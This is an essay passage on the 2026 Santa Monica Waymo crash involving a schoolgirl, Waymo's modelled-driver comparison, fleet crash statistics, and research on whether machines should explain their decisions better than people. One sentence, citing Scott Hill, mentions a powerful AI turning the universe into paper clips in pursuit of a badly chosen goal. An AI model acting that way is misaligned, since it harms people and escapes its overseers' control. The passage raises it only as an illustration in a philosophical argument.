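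## The Santa Monica collision: a robotaxi compared with a modelled driver

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit and slightly injured a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Within a week, Waymo claimed that an attentive human driver would have hit her much harder. It based this claim on a computer model of a driver, since no real driver could be tested in the same situation. Whether the claim is fair depends on what the modelled driver could do.

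### How the crash happened

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It draws on video from a school surveillance camera and from the car.

At about 8:30 in the morning, the taxi let a passenger out in front of the school. The empty taxi then turned left and drove north on 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at the corner. The girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, moved towards its front, and crossed the road quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and the taxi stopped almost at once. A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services.

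The taxi was within the 25 mph speed limit when it hit her, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. If the taxi had also obeyed the lower limit, it must have been accelerating as it drove past the queue.

The taxi didn't have to choose between victims, so this was not a crash dilemma. It braked, as most human drivers do in an emergency. People dispute whether it should have been going more slowly before she appeared.

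The road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. It describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB's later account describes it as waiting in the queue. NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to the posted limits, and what the taxi did after hitting the girl.

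Neither agency appears to have announced a finding. The NTSB's account of 3 March left the probable cause open, and in November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's investigation without reporting a result.

### Six miles an hour against fourteen

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that the taxi had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. The company claimed that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account includes the 17 mph figure but no contact speed. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the report that Waymo had to file, lists 6 mph, but that figure also comes from Waymo.

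If the figures are right, the difference in speed matters a lot, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. Since 6² / 14² = 36 / 196, or about 0.18, the girl took at most about 18 per cent of the energy that the modelled driver's car would have delivered. This is a simplification, since injuries also depend on which part of the body the car hits and how the person lands.

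Waymo attributed the 14 mph to "our peer-reviewed model" without naming it. The model was almost certainly NIEON, short for "Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict", which Waymo has since described as its established model. NIEON estimates when a sober driver who is watching the road would react. It assumes that drivers expect things to continue as usual, for instance that the lane ahead will stay clear. When events contradict this expectation, the driver's surprise builds up, and the driver responds once it is high enough.

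A response time isn't yet a contact speed. To get from one to the other, an analyst has to:

1. put the imaginary driver where the taxi was, at the same speed;
2. decide when the girl's movement would first have surprised the driver;
3. add the time that the model says the driver would need to respond;
4. assume how hard the driver would then brake, and work out the speed at the point where the car reached the girl.

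Waymo's post gives only the final figure, but we can estimate how much later the modelled driver braked. When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls by the same amount with every metre. In miles per hour, the taxi's fell by 17² − 6² = 253 and the driver's by 17² − 14² = 93. If both braked equally hard, the driver braked over little more than a third of the taxi's braking distance. At 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the driver started braking about 0.3 seconds after the taxi.

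Waymo's claim therefore depends on a very short delay before the modelled driver brakes, and small changes to that delay alter the result. On the same assumptions, a driver who reacted a tenth of a second sooner would have hit the girl at 12 mph. One who reacted two tenths later than the modelled driver would have hit her at the full 17 mph, before starting to brake. Real drivers differ by more than that in how long they take just to recognise a hazard and choose a response, so 14 mph is at best the middle of a wide range.

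### The model that followed

In June 2026 Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a more ambitious model, ReD ("Reference Driver"), in *Nature Communications*. Waymo uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo, so the company helped write the standard it applies to its own cars.

NIEON is mainly about when a driver reacts. The new model also covers what she does next and whether she changes her mind. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, start from a theory in neuroscience which treats all behaviour as an attempt to avoid surprise. A driver expects to stay in her lane at roughly her chosen speed, so a collision would be extremely surprising. Every 0.2 seconds the model goes through a cycle:

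1. It estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from how big the vehicle looks and how fast its image is growing. If the image is growing too slowly for a human eye to notice, the model doesn't notice either.
2. It updates its beliefs, which take the form of 75 guesses about where the other vehicle is and how it is moving, and projects each guess up to six seconds ahead. It favours futures in which the other driver follows the rules of the road, until that driver breaks one.
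3. It scores its current plan and measures how far the score falls short of the best possible. It adds this shortfall to a running total of surprise.
4. If the total is still below a threshold, the model extends its plan by one step. Otherwise it looks for a new one. It tries 100 combinations of braking, steering and accelerating, keeps the best ten, generates more like them, and repeats this for ten rounds.

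The third step is simple arithmetic:

new total = old total + λ × shortfall

where the threshold is 1 and λ sets how quickly surprise builds up. The scores in the fourth step favour plans that keep the car's speed, stay in the lane, avoid harsh braking or steering, and leave a safe gap. A collision costs a great deal, and more at higher speeds. The scores also reward plans that would give the driver useful information, although this made little difference in the tests.

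In one simulated run, the car in front suddenly brakes. The modelled driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 to build up enough surprise to abandon its plan, and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

The team compared the model with people in three situations. In the first, a car in front brakes, and the model's response times closely follow a published summary of earlier experiments. The second comes from a British simulator study in which an oncoming car swerved towards the participant's lane. Each of the study's three versions had 21 or 22 participants. In the version where the car headed straight at them, most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3 per cent of its runs.

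The third test is the most convincing because the researchers didn't adjust the model to fit it. They had set thirteen of the model's parameters by hand to fit the first two situations, and a model with that many adjustable parameters can fit many different results. They then tested the model, unchanged, on a Canadian study in which a car turned right at a red light into the participant's path. The model's typical response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. Like the participants, it usually avoided a crash if the other car had first stopped at the line, and often crashed if the other car hadn't. But there were only 26 human responses for each version.

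A model that crashes when people crash describes people well, but it is less obviously a good standard for a car. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate against the oncoming car fell from 82.3 to 51.6 per cent. When they removed the gradual build-up of surprise, it avoided every crash at the intersection. The modelled driver's skill therefore depends on its settings, which the team chose to match ordinary participants in a simulator.

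Waymo describes the result as a benchmark for a "careful and competent human driver". But an ordinary participant may be neither careful nor competent, and a lower benchmark makes the car look better. Choosing the benchmark is both a moral and a technical decision, much like choosing the weights in the Munich planner.

None of the three tests involved a pedestrian. Schumann and colleagues say the model still needs a better account of how drivers perceive things moving across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street. They also leave the full treatment of people hidden behind obstacles to later work. A crossing pedestrian and an obstructed view were the two main features of the Santa Monica crash, so a new calculation with ReD wouldn't yet settle what a human driver would have done there.

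Waymo has released research code for the model under a licence that lets academics use it. Outsiders can change λ and see how the modelled driver's reactions change. But they can't check the Santa Monica claim unless they also know when the taxi first detected the girl and where she was at each moment.

### Would a careful driver have been going 17 mph?

The 14 mph calculation starts the modelled driver at the taxi's position and speed. It therefore compares only which of them brakes sooner, and leaves out the possibility that a person would have approached the queue more slowly.

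Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to the claim on these grounds. Axios' *Robot vs. human* reports his view that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so avoided the panic stop. He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

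We can test this roughly with the taxi's own figures. Braking reduced the square of its speed, in mph, by 253 before it reached the girl. With the same braking over the same distance, a car would have stopped short of her if it had started at less than about 16 mph, the square root of 253. The taxi was going only about 1 mph faster than that. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, it would have stopped before hitting her.

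The same method shows how much foresight is worth compared with quick reactions. The driver's late start cost her 253 − 93 = 160 at 17 mph. At lower speeds it costs her proportionately less, because she covers less ground before she brakes. If she starts at speed v, the square of her contact speed is therefore

v² − 253 + 160 × v / 17

| Speed before braking | Taxi's contact speed | Contact speed of the driver who reacts later |
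|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops short | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | stops short | 6 mph |
| 11 mph | stops short | stops short |

A driver with ordinary reactions would have done as well as the taxi if driving 4 mph slower, and at 11 mph would have avoided hitting the girl. These speeds are low but natural beside a line of cars outside a school. Koopman's objection is therefore strong if careful drivers do slow down that much there.

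These simplified calculations assume that the car brakes steadily from the same point whatever its speed, and that the girl stays in its path. She came from the taxi's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. A car that reached her a moment later might have missed her without stopping.

The top row of the table supports the case for the taxi. William Riggs, who studies transport at the University of San Francisco, argued in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit and that a faster car would have hit the girl harder. By the same calculation, someone driving at the legal 25 mph would hardly have braked before hitting her, with about three times the energy of the modelled driver's impact. Riggs and Koopman can both be right, because Riggs compares the taxi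 with how people actually drive on such streets and Koopman with how they ought to drive.

Once the girl was visible, the taxi seems to have reacted faster than a person could, but foresight was up to its designers. Its speed beside the queue followed from decisions that people at Waymo had made, or left to training, long before that morning. Lin's point about designers' extra time applies fully to those decisions, since anyone could have anticipated that children get out of cars near schools.

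Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, wants Waymo to release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged from behind the SUV. If the cameras recorded a door opening or a child's head moving along the queue, the taxi had a warning that the modelled driver would also have had. Otherwise, it had only the general signs of a school morning to go on. Wessling (2026), in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*, adds that the 14 mph figure is hard to verify without the video.

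NHTSA told Waymo to supply video from 30 seconds before contact, the taxi's planned paths, and its predictions of how the people around it would move. It also asked for a brief explanation of the decision-making that led to the collision. This material is close to what a philosopher would mean by a faithful explanation, since the planned paths would show whether the taxi had allowed for a child stepping out.

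The public copy of Waymo's reply contains these questions but not the answers. There may be good reasons to withhold some answers, such as a nine-year-old's privacy. An official who can see the whole file is also a real check on the company, as in the EU court's ruling about credit scores. But Waymo published the one comparison that favours it, promising transparency in the title, and readers can't check that comparison against the evidence.

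### The fleet's record

One crash is weak evidence of how safe a fleet is when it has driven hundreds of millions of miles. In an analysis Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo found that its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. If 841 is 82 per cent of the human total, people would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars had about 185. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, but warns that the results depend on the method.

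The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, thinks people ignore such figures because they compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. His example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions. Nobody was hurt, but the story made the local news. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers. Slotkin also cites earlier Waymo figures, which showed 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 220 million miles.

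Waymo calculated all of these numbers itself, but there is independent support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but the two are compatible because Waymo's figure covers only crashes that injured someone.

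Critics have also questioned the institute's result. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) points to one city where the comparison looks less favourable. A fair comparison must use human drivers on the same kinds of road and count crashes by the same rules. These are reasons to doubt the exact percentage, but only very large errors could cancel a threefold difference in an independent study and a fivefold one in Waymo's. Waymo's cars are therefore very probably safer than human drivers overall where they operate.

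A low overall crash rate can still hide a weakness in one kind of place. Suppose a fleet drives 1 per cent of its miles near schools at drop-off time and crashes there twice as often as human drivers do. If it crashes 84 per cent less often on its other miles, and human drivers crash at the same rate everywhere, its overall rate is 0.99 × 0.16 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.18 of the human rate. That is an 82 per cent reduction, but children would bear most of the extra risk near schools.

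These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that Waymo's cars are worse than people around schools. But regulators have found a related fault. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether 2,895 of the cars still drive past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo had recalled its cars over this fault in December 2025, after a software update meant to fix it. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

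### Does a better record answer the demand for reasons?

A good safety record is probably the most important reason for a city to allow driverless taxis, as Woods would say. By the German commission's vaccination argument, if the taxis lower the risk to pedestrians, the girl also benefited from that lower risk before the collision.

Her parents could accept all this and still ask why the taxi was doing 17 mph beside a queue of cars outside a school. They can't find the answer in the record, because it compares Waymo's cars with human drivers and not with Waymo cars made to drive differently. A fleet that slowed to 13 mph beside such queues would probably have at least as good a record, so the record can't be the reason for choosing 17.

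Waymo may have a reason for not having its car drive more slowly. Very slow cars can provoke the drivers behind them into overtaking, which would be dangerous near children. It may also be hard to define where the extra caution should begin and end. The 15 mph zone already set such limits, and the crash happened just outside them. Or the software may have let the car speed up because the zone had ended, without anyone at Waymo having considered what a line of waiting cars might mean.

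Waymo owes the parents a different reply in each case. The first two replies would be arguments that traffic engineers could test, and the last would be an admission that nobody had made the decision. Slowing from 17 to 15 mph adds less than two seconds to every hundred metres. If Waymo thinks those seconds are worth the extra risk to children, or that slowing down would create a greater risk, it can say so without revealing any code.

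## People who cannot explain their own moral judgements

A parent driving past that queue at 17 mph might not have been able to explain her speed either, beyond saying that it felt safe. Those who want machines to reason openly often assume that people have reasons for their choices and can report them, at least when they aren't in a hurry. Psychologists have tested this assumption on people who had plenty of time to think.

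### Keeping a verdict after the reasons fail

Around 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In their best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, decide to have sex once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer asked whether this was OK, then argued against any student who said no. If the student brought up birth defects, the interviewer mentioned the contraception, and if the student brought up emotional harm, the interviewer pointed out that there wasn't any.

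Only 20 per cent of the students approved at first, and 32 per cent by the end. Most of the rest did not change their minds, and many said something like "I just know it's wrong". Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". They concluded that a flash of disgust produces the judgement and that people look for reasons afterwards.

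The same students were much better at explaining their judgements about Heinz, a man in another story who considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* explains that the researchers expected this story to prompt dispassionate reasoning. By the researchers' count, 23 students said they couldn't explain their view of Julie and Mark, but only 2 said so about Heinz. The interviews therefore don't show that people are generally unable to give moral reasons.

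Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students did have a reason, but that the interviewer had in effect forbidden them to use it. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer. Someone who doesn't believe that an act was harmless has an ordinary reason to condemn it.

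They then repeated the interview with 28 other students. Of the 21 who disapproved, 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 expected bad consequences for the siblings or people close to them. When the interviewer pointed out this contradiction, about a third couldn't account for it. Most of the others said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons, or thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would occur. Some had also given up reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't address, such as that the siblings could have been hurt, which is much the same reason we condemn drunk drivers who get home safely.

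In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason for their judgement. To qualify, a student had to believe both that the siblings came to no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen did, and four of those had still said the act was not OK. One of the four said he had only been describing what society thinks, and two changed their minds about something when they saw the inconsistency. That left one dumbfounded student out of 53, or about 2 per cent.

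This figure may understate how common dumbfounding is. The other 39 students couldn't have counted as dumbfounded because they held beliefs that could support disapproval, but having such a belief doesn't show that it produced the judgement. Some people may expect harm because they already think the act is wrong, as Royzman and colleagues accept. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Royzman's method had a false exclusion rate of 50 per cent, meaning it often left out people who belonged in the count. A later method with a rate below 10 per cent still found some dumbfounding. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) found dumbfounding rates of 20 and 16 per cent in computer versions of the task.

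So dumbfounding probably does happen, but to a minority of people. The 2023 paper also suggests that it happens with taboos such as incest because people learn that they are wrong without discussing why, and so have no reasons ready when asked. If so, we should expect less dumbfounding about crashes, which people discuss a great deal.

### Principles that people follow but can't state

A person who gives a reason for a moral judgement may still not know which features of the case influenced it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested this with pairs of stories that differed in only one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, so that his body slows it and saves five people. In another, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track but, as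 a side effect, drops a man onto that track, where the boxcar hits him. Both men kill one person to save five, but only Evan needs the boxcar to hit his victim.

The researchers tested three principles:

- Action: harming someone by acting is worse than harming them by failing to act.
- Intention: harm used as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.
- Contact: harming someone by touching them is worse than doing so without touching them.

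On a website, 332 people rated how permissible each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. In 17 of the 18 pairs, average ratings differed significantly in the direction that the principle predicts. The website then showed people pairs that they had rated differently and asked them to justify the difference. The researchers analysed 526 answers, some of which fell under more than one heading:

| Principle behind the pair | Gave an adequate reason | Unsure how to justify it | Denied any moral difference | Blamed a slip or assumed facts not in the story |
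|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Contact | 60% | 4% | 13% | 32% |
| Intention | 32% | 22% | 17% | 29% |

People could usually explain why they judged an action more harshly than an omission, but fewer than a third could explain why they judged Evan more harshly than Dennis. Some said they had clicked the wrong button. A few no doubt had, but misclicks should be equally common for every principle. People gave such excuses after 9 per cent of the intention pairs they had judged and only 5 per cent of the action pairs. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people confabulated some of the excuses because they couldn't justify their own ratings.

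The high figure for actions doesn't prove that people reasoned their way to those judgements. They knew the principle but, as the researchers acknowledge, may have thought of it only when the website asked. Their reasons could therefore be adequate without explaining how they reached their judgements.

This affects how designers should consult the public. If a carmaker asked people which principles its cars should follow, many would say it is worse to swerve into someone than to fail to avoid them. Few would mention the difference between using a person as a shield and hitting one as a side effect, although this distinction changes their judgements. The carmaker would discover the distinction only by showing people pairs of cases. It would then have to ask whether the principle is good, because people can also follow a bad principle without noticing.

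### Arguing for the opposite view

In a Swedish experiment, people defended moral opinions that they had rejected a few minutes earlier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the page. When people turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed a version in which "forbidden" had become "permitted", so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now seemed to have strongly supported it.

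The experimenter asked each person to read out three answers, two of which the trick had reversed, and to explain them. People noticed 47 per cent of the reversals, including those they said only afterwards had seemed wrong. Of the participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for it coherently. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

People cared about at least some of these opinions. The reversals that people missed had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral views in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else. Politically active people, though, noticed more of the changes to current issues, such as surveillance, than to abstract principles.

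This is stronger evidence of confabulation than the interviews about Julie and Mark, because we know what the person originally answered. If she opposed surveillance and then sincerely argues that it keeps people safe, that argument can't be why she opposed it. But she may still have had a reason for her first answer. A thoughtful person can describe both the advantages and the drawbacks of surveillance. She trusted the written answer over her memory and gave the considerations that fitted it. The experiment therefore shows that we can't tell from a fluent, sincere explanation how someone reached a decision, but it doesn't show that the decision was groundless.

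### When an intuition deserves trust

A judgement that someone can't explain may still be a good one. The philosopher Peter Railton defends intuition because he thinks our feelings about situations come from a system that learns, adjusting its expectations as we see what helps and harms people. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say what has changed. On this view, the students who condemned Julie and Mark may have been responding to a real risk they had learned to recognise, even if they couldn't describe it to a hostile interviewer. Lacewing discusses how people could shape their intuitions into moral expertise, and argues for a strong connection between intuition and reason, provided we understand reason broadly and expertise narrowly.

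Railton explains how an intuition could be reliable, but we still need to know which ones are. Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain regular patterns that a person could learn, and she must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess players and firefighters often meet these conditions, but people who forecast politics years ahead mostly don't, even when they feel confident.

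*Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) argues from experiments that trial judges mostly decide by intuition and sometimes override it by deliberating. Judges get a lot of practice but little feedback. According to figures cited in the article, appeal courts reversed the trial court in only 1.3 per cent of the cases filed in American federal trial courts, so a judge whose hunches were often wrong might not find out for years.

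Crash dilemmas fail the practice condition. If one occurs every 12 billion miles, as estimated earlier, a driver who covers 600,000 miles in her life would meet one, on average, every 20,000 lifetimes. She also wouldn't get much useful feedback from it. Braking on a wet road teaches a driver how long it takes to stop, but hitting an old woman instead of a child wouldn't teach her whether she had made the right choice.

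She might bring moral intuitions from other experience. Most people have looked after someone vulnerable, and have been corrected since childhood on how they treat children. This experience may support a general sense that children need extra protection, but it gives much weaker support for a precise choice about which of two strangers in the road will die.

Intuition is more reliable in the driving before an emergency than during the emergency itself. Someone who has driven for twenty years has passed thousands of parked cars, and may slow down beside a line of them without thinking about why. But experience can also mislead her. A driver who speeds past a school will almost always do so without hitting anyone. Each safe trip may make the speed feel more reasonable, so an experienced driver's unease is a better guide than her confidence.

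### Is it unfair to ask more of machines?

If people often can't report what moved them, it may be unfair to reject software for the same failing. The best-known version of this argument is in Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People have little access to what produces their decisions, and often invent plausible reasons afterwards.
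2. We still accept practical reasons from them, such as "I thought the road was clear", and don't ask how their brains work.
3. Software can provide explanations of the same kind.
4. So we shouldn't demand more of software, such as an account of its inner workings.

The third step relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways to explain what something does. We can explain a chess computer by its physics, by the design of its program, or by taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as if it had beliefs and aims. For example, we might say that it moved its queen because it "wanted" to protect its king. Taking this stance is legitimate if it helps us predict the next move. Zerilli and colleagues think this is the kind of explanation we need from both people and programs.

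The experiments only partly support the first step. They show that people sometimes confabulate and that some principles are hard to state, but most people could explain why they judged actions more harshly than omissions. It is fair to say that people are often opaque, but showing that they are as opaque as a large neural network would take much more evidence.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because we accept brief reasons from a friend but ask more of people who have power over others. Guthrie and colleagues treat the opacity of human judgement as a problem to reduce. They respond to their findings about judges by considering written opinions, training, feedback and checklists. If fairness requires one standard for people and machines, we could reach it either by asking less of software or by asking more of judges and doctors.

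The British Psychological Society reports a practical version of the argument from researchers who warn against holding accurate but inscrutable algorithms to a higher standard than less accurate humans "that we delude ourselves to understand". This is a good argument for using a program that has been shown to be more accurate. It is weaker where people disagree about what counts as accurate, as they did about the British liver score.

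### Looking inside the machine

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) describe two situations in which they think we should ask more of machines. Their first example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. Software that controlled the plane's angle relied heavily on a single sensor. The sensor failed and signalled that the nose was too high, so the software pushed the nose down.

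From the intentional stance, we could say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct this. That description is true but incomplete, and it wouldn't help an engineer prevent the next crash. She needs to know that the design let one faulty sensor bring down the plane.

An opponent could reply that we sometimes explain people's behaviour this way too. Some people with a neurological disorder shout obscenities they don't mean, and we explain this by the disorder, not by a wish to insult anyone. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept the comparison but point out that we can usually find out more about a program's design than about a brain's, and that we can change the program. This greater control makes us more responsible for what the program does.

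This argument succeeds, and its best point is the one about control, because that would hold even if brains and programs were equally hard to understand. It is close to Lin's point that designers have time that drivers lack. But it doesn't follow that everyone affected by a decision should receive the design details. An investigator needed to know about the sensor, but a credit applicant is usually better off with an explanation she can follow.

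The second situation involves programs that nobody can describe in terms of beliefs and aims. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures from 1,200 input values. One of the features it relies on might be

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of one pixel. The network may be right nearly every time, but no ordinary belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to this formula. A second program could offer an approximate translation, but we couldn't check whether it was faithful, because we don't know what the original feature means. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we have to fall back on explaining the design, and so have to apply a double standard.

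This conclusion doesn't quite follow. If we expect practical reasons from people and a network can't provide any, the network fails the standard we already apply to people, so we don't need a higher one to object to it. The formula also wouldn't help someone the network had misjudged, because she could read it and still not know why it counted against her. The example works better as an objection to Zerilli's third step, because it shows that software can't always explain itself the way humans do.

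### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and says that he lacked experience. She may be confabulating, and may really have been put off by his accent. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) argues that her explanation still commits her to the reason she gave, whereas a machine's explanation doesn't commit the machine. She knows her colleagues will call her inconsistent if she hires someone with even less experience next week, so she will tend to bring her later decisions into line with what she said. The reason she gave can therefore become true of her later decisions even if it was false of this one.

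Peters supports this with later choice-blindness studies. In one, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the pictures before asking them to explain their choice. When they later chose again, they tended to pick the face they had defended instead of the one they had first preferred. In a study of political opinions, people's reversed views were still detectable a week later, especially if they had given reasons for them.

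Programs that explain other programs usually have no such effect. LIME, a common method, makes small changes to the inputs, observes how the decision changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Peters imagines applying such a method to a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The method reports that the program relies on age, when it really relies on ethnicity, which correlates with age in the records. The report doesn't alter the program, so the report will stay wrong until a human notices.

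Peters has found a real difference, but it helps fewer people than one might hope. The recruiter's future consistency won't help the applicant with the accent get back the job he has already lost. A vague reason also commits her to very little. If she had said that he "wasn't a good fit", she could keep rejecting people for their accents without contradicting herself.

In the choice-blindness studies, people stuck to opinions that an experimenter had tricked them into defending. This consistency makes them easier to predict, but it doesn't make their reasons any better.

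Peters also infers that people's explanations must be fairly reliable because we don't often catch each other being inconsistent. But inconsistency can be hard to see, as in the invented case of the bank that required higher credit scores from black applicants, because most applicants never see another applicant's file.

The difference also doesn't show whose explanations are more accurate. Suppose the recruiter's stated reasons predict 60 per cent of her later decisions, and criticism gradually raises this to 80 per cent. A program whose explanations predict 90 per cent of its decisions would still be easier to predict, even if its explanations never improved. Peters doesn't know of any study that has compared people with programs in this way, and claims only that people are sometimes more transparent.

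Peters adds, in keeping with Railton's point, that a doctor's quick judgement may come from rules she learned and applied slowly until they became habits. She may have forgotten the reasons for them, but other people examined those reasons when they trained her. A network that finds its own correlations has no such history. This counts in the doctor's favour if her training was sound, though Peters accepts that people also absorb prejudices in the same way.

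His argument compares one person with one program and leaves out the people who make and run the program. A company can commit itself to a reason even if its software can't. If Waymo announced that its cars slow down wherever children might step out from between vehicles, and one of them didn't, the company would face the same charge of inconsistency as the recruiter. Waymo could then retrain the software until its cars did slow down.

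### Familiar opacity and strange opacity

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill rejects the argument that if we tolerate hidden processes in people, we should tolerate them in machines. He thinks it fails even if people and machines are equally opaque, because our tolerance should depend on what the hidden processes might do. Nobody knows exactly how a human brain reaches a decision, but we know that it won't decide to turn the universe into paper clips, a standard example of how a powerful AI might carry out a badly chosen goal. We have no comparable assurance about software that learns in ways we don't understand.

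Hill also discusses discrimination, so his argument doesn't depend on such extreme cases. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are biased too, but Hill worries that software may produce new forms of bias, hidden in new ways. We have some idea of what to look for in a prejudiced manager, but a hiring program might reject people for a combination of facts that nobody would think to check.

Hill describes human opacity as stable, uniform and safe. "Safe" is too strong, given the harm people have done to one another, and the experiments on choice blindness hardly suggest stability. But his argument only requires human opacity to be more stable, uniform and safe than machine opacity. From over a century of experience, insurers and police know that drivers look at their phones, brake too late and freeze, and roads and laws are designed with these failures in mind.

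Uniformity is more complicated than he allows. The cars in a fleet may all run the same software, which makes them more alike than any two drivers. That helps testers, because what they learn about one car applies to the rest. It also means a hidden fault is in every car, whereas drivers' mistakes vary from person to person.

Hill's reasoning can help defenders of machines. If a machine's opacity is a problem because it might be dangerous, then a long safety record makes the problem smaller. Waymo's record over hundreds of millions of miles is such evidence, but it covers only the versions of the software that drove those miles. An update can change how the cars behave in situations that the old versions handled well.

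### What equal standards would require

Hill would see no relevant difference between people and opaque AI if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as we do, and we had watched it long enough to find it as predictable as people. He also says we shouldn't trust new kinds of human with our decisions if they changed as fast as software and might be as indifferent to our interests.

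The other arguments suggest that the machine's explanations would also have to predict its later decisions at least as well as people's explanations predict theirs. Peters reports that Zerilli later proposed roughly this test. Researchers could run it by giving observers the explanations and asking them to guess what the recruiter or the program will do next. The arguments also suggest that someone would have to take responsibility for the machine's explanations, as the recruiter does for their own, and change the system when its decisions didn't match them.

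A carmaker might eventually meet all of these conditions. It would still have the control that Günther and Kasirzadeh describe, because its engineers can test the car, inspect its design and change it before anyone gets hurt, which nobody can do with a driver's brain. So even if the car were as predictable as a person, its designers would have more to explain than the driver does, at least about the choices they made in advance.

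## Language models that give reasons for moral verdicts

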